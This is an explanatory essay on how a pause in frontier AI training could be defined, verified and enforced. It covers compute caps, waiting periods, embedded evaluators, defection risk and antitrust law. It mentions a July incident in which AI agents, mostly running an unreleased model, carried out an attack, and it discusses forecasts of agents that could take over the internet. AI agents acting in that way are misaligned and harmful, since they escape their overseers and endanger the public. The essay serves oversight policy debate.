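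The November delay is the best evidence that a developer will slow down before something goes wrong. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research runs continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

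It is hard to judge how much Anthropic lost by waiting, because only the company knows whether it would otherwise have been ready to start in November. It also had new products to sell in the meantime, having released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 that month, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

### Where would the line be?

The soy traders' rule was based on a date, a map and a minimum area. A pause on AI needs a similar rule for telling forbidden work from permitted work. Amodei's proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) doesn't supply such a rule, because he isn't asking for a pause. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

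**Training compute** is the easiest quantity to write into a rule. Developers count it in operations, the individual sums that chips perform. In June Anthropic proposed regulating developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That figure may suit a law on testing, but a pause would need a much higher one. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second and spend 40% of their capacity on useful work. It would reach the threshold in:

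10^25 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds, or about three days

The same chips would take about 290 days to reach 10^27. A developer knows before it starts a run whether the run will break such a cap. The developer could stop just below the cap and resume from the saved model a month later, so the cap would have to apply to a model's total training compute, much as the Soy Working Group added up adjacent clearings. Better training methods are a harder problem, because they let developers build a stronger model with the same compute. Anthropic expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall, and wants regulators to switch eventually to limits on capability.

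**Measured capability** is closer to the danger. Holland & Knight gives the example of a model that can exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate. Its developer would have to meet agreed safety standards before developing it further or releasing it. But a test can find a breach only after the developer has trained the model, and by then somebody could steal it. Results also depend on how hard the testers try. If the limit is a 50% success rate and a model scores 48%, its developer has little reason to try again with better tools.

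In **reinforcement learning**, a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. OpenAI's August halt applied only to runs that the company itself classed as "deployment-focused". A ban on all reinforcement learning would be clearer, but it would also stop developers from using the method to make models safer.

**Release** is the easiest line for the public to watch. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues for drawing the line there, as drug regulators do, so that laboratories could develop whatever they like but would have to prove it safe before selling it. The July attack is a strong argument against relying on that line, because about 95% of the agents involved were running an unreleased research model. The EU's AI Act has the same gap. Its rules generally don't cover internal research models, according to Huijts's *Pacing Frontier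 AI Models*.

Amodei's newer idea is a waiting period. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. In a second essay, on 30 November, he suggested that the law could require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a developer trains such a model every four months, a 14-day wait adds at most 12% to each cycle, and a 60- to 90-day wait adds at most 50–75%. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

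| Line | When a breach becomes visible | Easiest way round |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before or during the run, to somebody inside | Methods that need less compute |
| Measured capability | After training | Weak testing |
| Reinforcement-learning runs | During the run, to somebody inside | Describing the run as something else |
| Release | At once, to everybody | Using the model internally |
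| Waiting period | During the wait, to somebody inside | Using a slightly older model |

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, answered Amodei's second essay the same day by proposing evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would first need to agree on a measure of intelligence.

A workable pause would probably combine a cap on total training compute with a waiting period, since neither requires testing a finished model. But outsiders can't see whether a developer has breached either one.

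### Looking inside a data centre

The soy pact could rely on PRODES because satellite images show where forest has been cleared. Satellite images can also reveal a large data centre and help analysts estimate its power use, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Developers would keep selling existing models during a pause, so their data centres would stay busy.

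Tracking chips helps only a little more. Amodei supports a chip security bill in Congress. The version introduced in 2025 would require a way to check the location of exported chips, mainly to catch smugglers. An inspector could use such a system to find 100,000 undeclared chips, but not to learn what they were computing.

Verifying a pause therefore requires someone inside the company. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same kind of access as employees, who would check that a company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI followed. An evaluator who can see a company's list of training runs could catch a breach that satellites would miss.

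Relying on evaluators has three problems, one of which is limited access. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the idea, writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. A company could hide a forbidden run from them.

Another problem is the independence of evaluators. Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. A firm that earns $200 million a year from a client has an obvious reason not to upset it. The magazine also objects to METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, because a man who co-founded one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. That link is much less direct than Accenture's fee.

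Evaluators also can't punish developers. Amodei compares evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks listen to supervisors because the government can penalise them. The soy traders' monitors couldn't fine anyone either, but any farmer they found in violation lost her buyers. By contrast, no customer has promised to stop buying from an AI developer that fails an inspection.

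The White House has added a weaker check. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord that nobody can enforce in court. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by 31 January. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January. These milestones could make incidents harder to hide, but none limits what a company may train.

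### Companies that don't sign

The accord's signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They include most of America's frontier developers, so the absence of foreign developers is a bigger problem than any American ones still missing.

Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies kept their pace, his six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a year's pause by American developers alone would use up all of it. Chinese developers might slow down once they had no newer American models to learn from, but nobody can say by how much.

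Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. That makes it less risky for the US to pause, but it also makes China less likely to do so. China's state-run *Global Times* described his September proposal as an attempt to curb the country's AI development, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Open-weight models add a different problem, because anyone can download them and their developers can't recall them. In September Xiaomi said its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. The gap can't be converted directly into months of lead, but it suggests that if developers paused at today's frontier, open models would still have some catching up to do. Once they caught up, a paused developer's customers could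 get an equally good model from a company that never agreed to pause.

### Would one defector be enough?

Soy buyers could tolerate a little cheating because the forest on compliant farms was still standing. If the main danger in AI is that someone builds a model nobody can control, one developer out of five could cause a disaster even if the other four kept a pause perfectly.

How far this is true depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose that each of five developers has a 2% chance a year of losing control of a model with terrible results, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is:

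1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

If four of them pause and their risk falls to zero, 2% remains, so the pause removes about four-fifths of the risk despite the defector. On these assumptions, partial compliance is worth having for AI, as it is for soy.

The sum looks much worse if the defector reacts by hiring the others' researchers, winning their customers and spending the money on faster, less careful training. Its own risk could then rise to 10%, and the pause would have achieved nothing. If a dangerous model is certain to appear once anyone reaches a given level of capability, the pause can only delay it, and only when the defector starts from behind. A delay could still be valuable. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two for safety research before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

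Developers could also make the pause conditional, so that all of them may restart if one breaks it. That limits what honest companies lose, but it works only if they find the breach quickly. The soy traders could wait a year after the harvest to publish a block list, but that would be too slow for AI developers, whose lead over one another is a few months.

### When rivals agree to go slower

Brazil's competition authority opened a case against the soy traders 19 years after they signed the moratorium. Four consumers sued the AI developers six days after Amodei's first essay, before the companies had announced any joint limit.

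Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, bans unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts treat some agreements, including price-fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal in themselves, whatever good they did. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight thinks a pause could count as a limit on output, and that the choice between the two tests would decide the case.

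A good motive might not protect AI developers from antitrust law if they agree to pause. An engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe work, and the US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978.

Anthropic can delay its own model by six weeks without an agreement with anyone. If it and OpenAI agreed to wait, they could be breaking the law. Developers would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and set their own timetables, as Holland & Knight suggests, but that wouldn't be a pause.

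The consumers' lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, seeks triple damages from Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, and an order against the alleged agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents and relies almost entirely on public statements. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' support as acceptance. A judge may well decide that general agreement about safety isn't a contract to slow down. But the suit is awkward for campaigners, because a public promise to pause if competitors do looks much more like an offer than Amodei's essay did.

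Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. In September OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company needed no waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, and had been doing so for several weeks. By October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

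Lehane is probably right about most safety talks. US authorities said in a 2014 statement on cybersecurity that companies could generally share technical information about threats. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that the statement doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The government also withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

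Officials have offered to listen but have shown little enthusiasm. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

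EU law starts from a similar principle. European Law Blog's *Collective compliance at the expense of competitive uncertainty?* explains that Article 101 of the EU's main treaty restricts agreements between competitors, and that each company must decide independently how to behave in the market. Huijts thinks developers could discuss common safety standards if they didn't obstruct new competitors, but distinguishes this from an agreement to limit output. The treaty can exempt agreements that promote technical progress and benefit consumers, though an agreement to slow technical progress would fit this exemption poorly. The EU's antitrust chief has also argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Perlman, 2026).

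A law setting the limit would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies that obey the same rule don't need an agreement with one another.

### Whether to pause at all

Supporters of starting with a voluntary pause can point out that the soy traders also began with a two-year promise and no monitoring system. Developers could start with a short joint halt, find out where the definitions fail, and let evaluators learn what to look for. Developers have already learned something about stopping from their separate halts in 2026, but nothing about trusting each other. A short halt is also much easier to abandon than a law, which is an advantage if the danger turns out to be smaller than feared.

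According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei, by contrast, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has benefits, and because he thinks developers can build it safely. The first reason would disappear if China joined. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would then support a pause or still oppose it for the sake of the benefits. His answer would show how much of the disagreement is about China.

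Others think no pause is warranted. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards for the July test, and that Amodei doesn't explain how he gets from that incident to agents that could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. That is a fair criticism of the forecast. The incident by itself is a better argument for stronger test environments than for a halt to training. But Amodei also argues that AI now speeds up the building of more AI. That argument doesn't depend on the incident, so the article's objection doesn't refute it.

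*Il Foglio* also suspects Anthropic of trying to raise its rivals' costs. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint, and the White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Anthropic stands to gain from rules that small companies can't afford to follow. But its proposed thresholds would exempt most small companies, and delaying its model by six weeks gives rivals time to catch up.

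The events of 2026 best support the view that only a law or treaty will hold. Anthropic cancelled its pause promise when competition made it inconvenient. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all, and Amodei now agrees that only legislation can ensure wide compliance. His five principles include independent testing, with government power to block dangerous models. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

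Their ban would still need a measurable limit, and a treaty with China would need inspectors whom both governments trusted. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes some legislation more likely. But Trump can veto it, and in September he rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".
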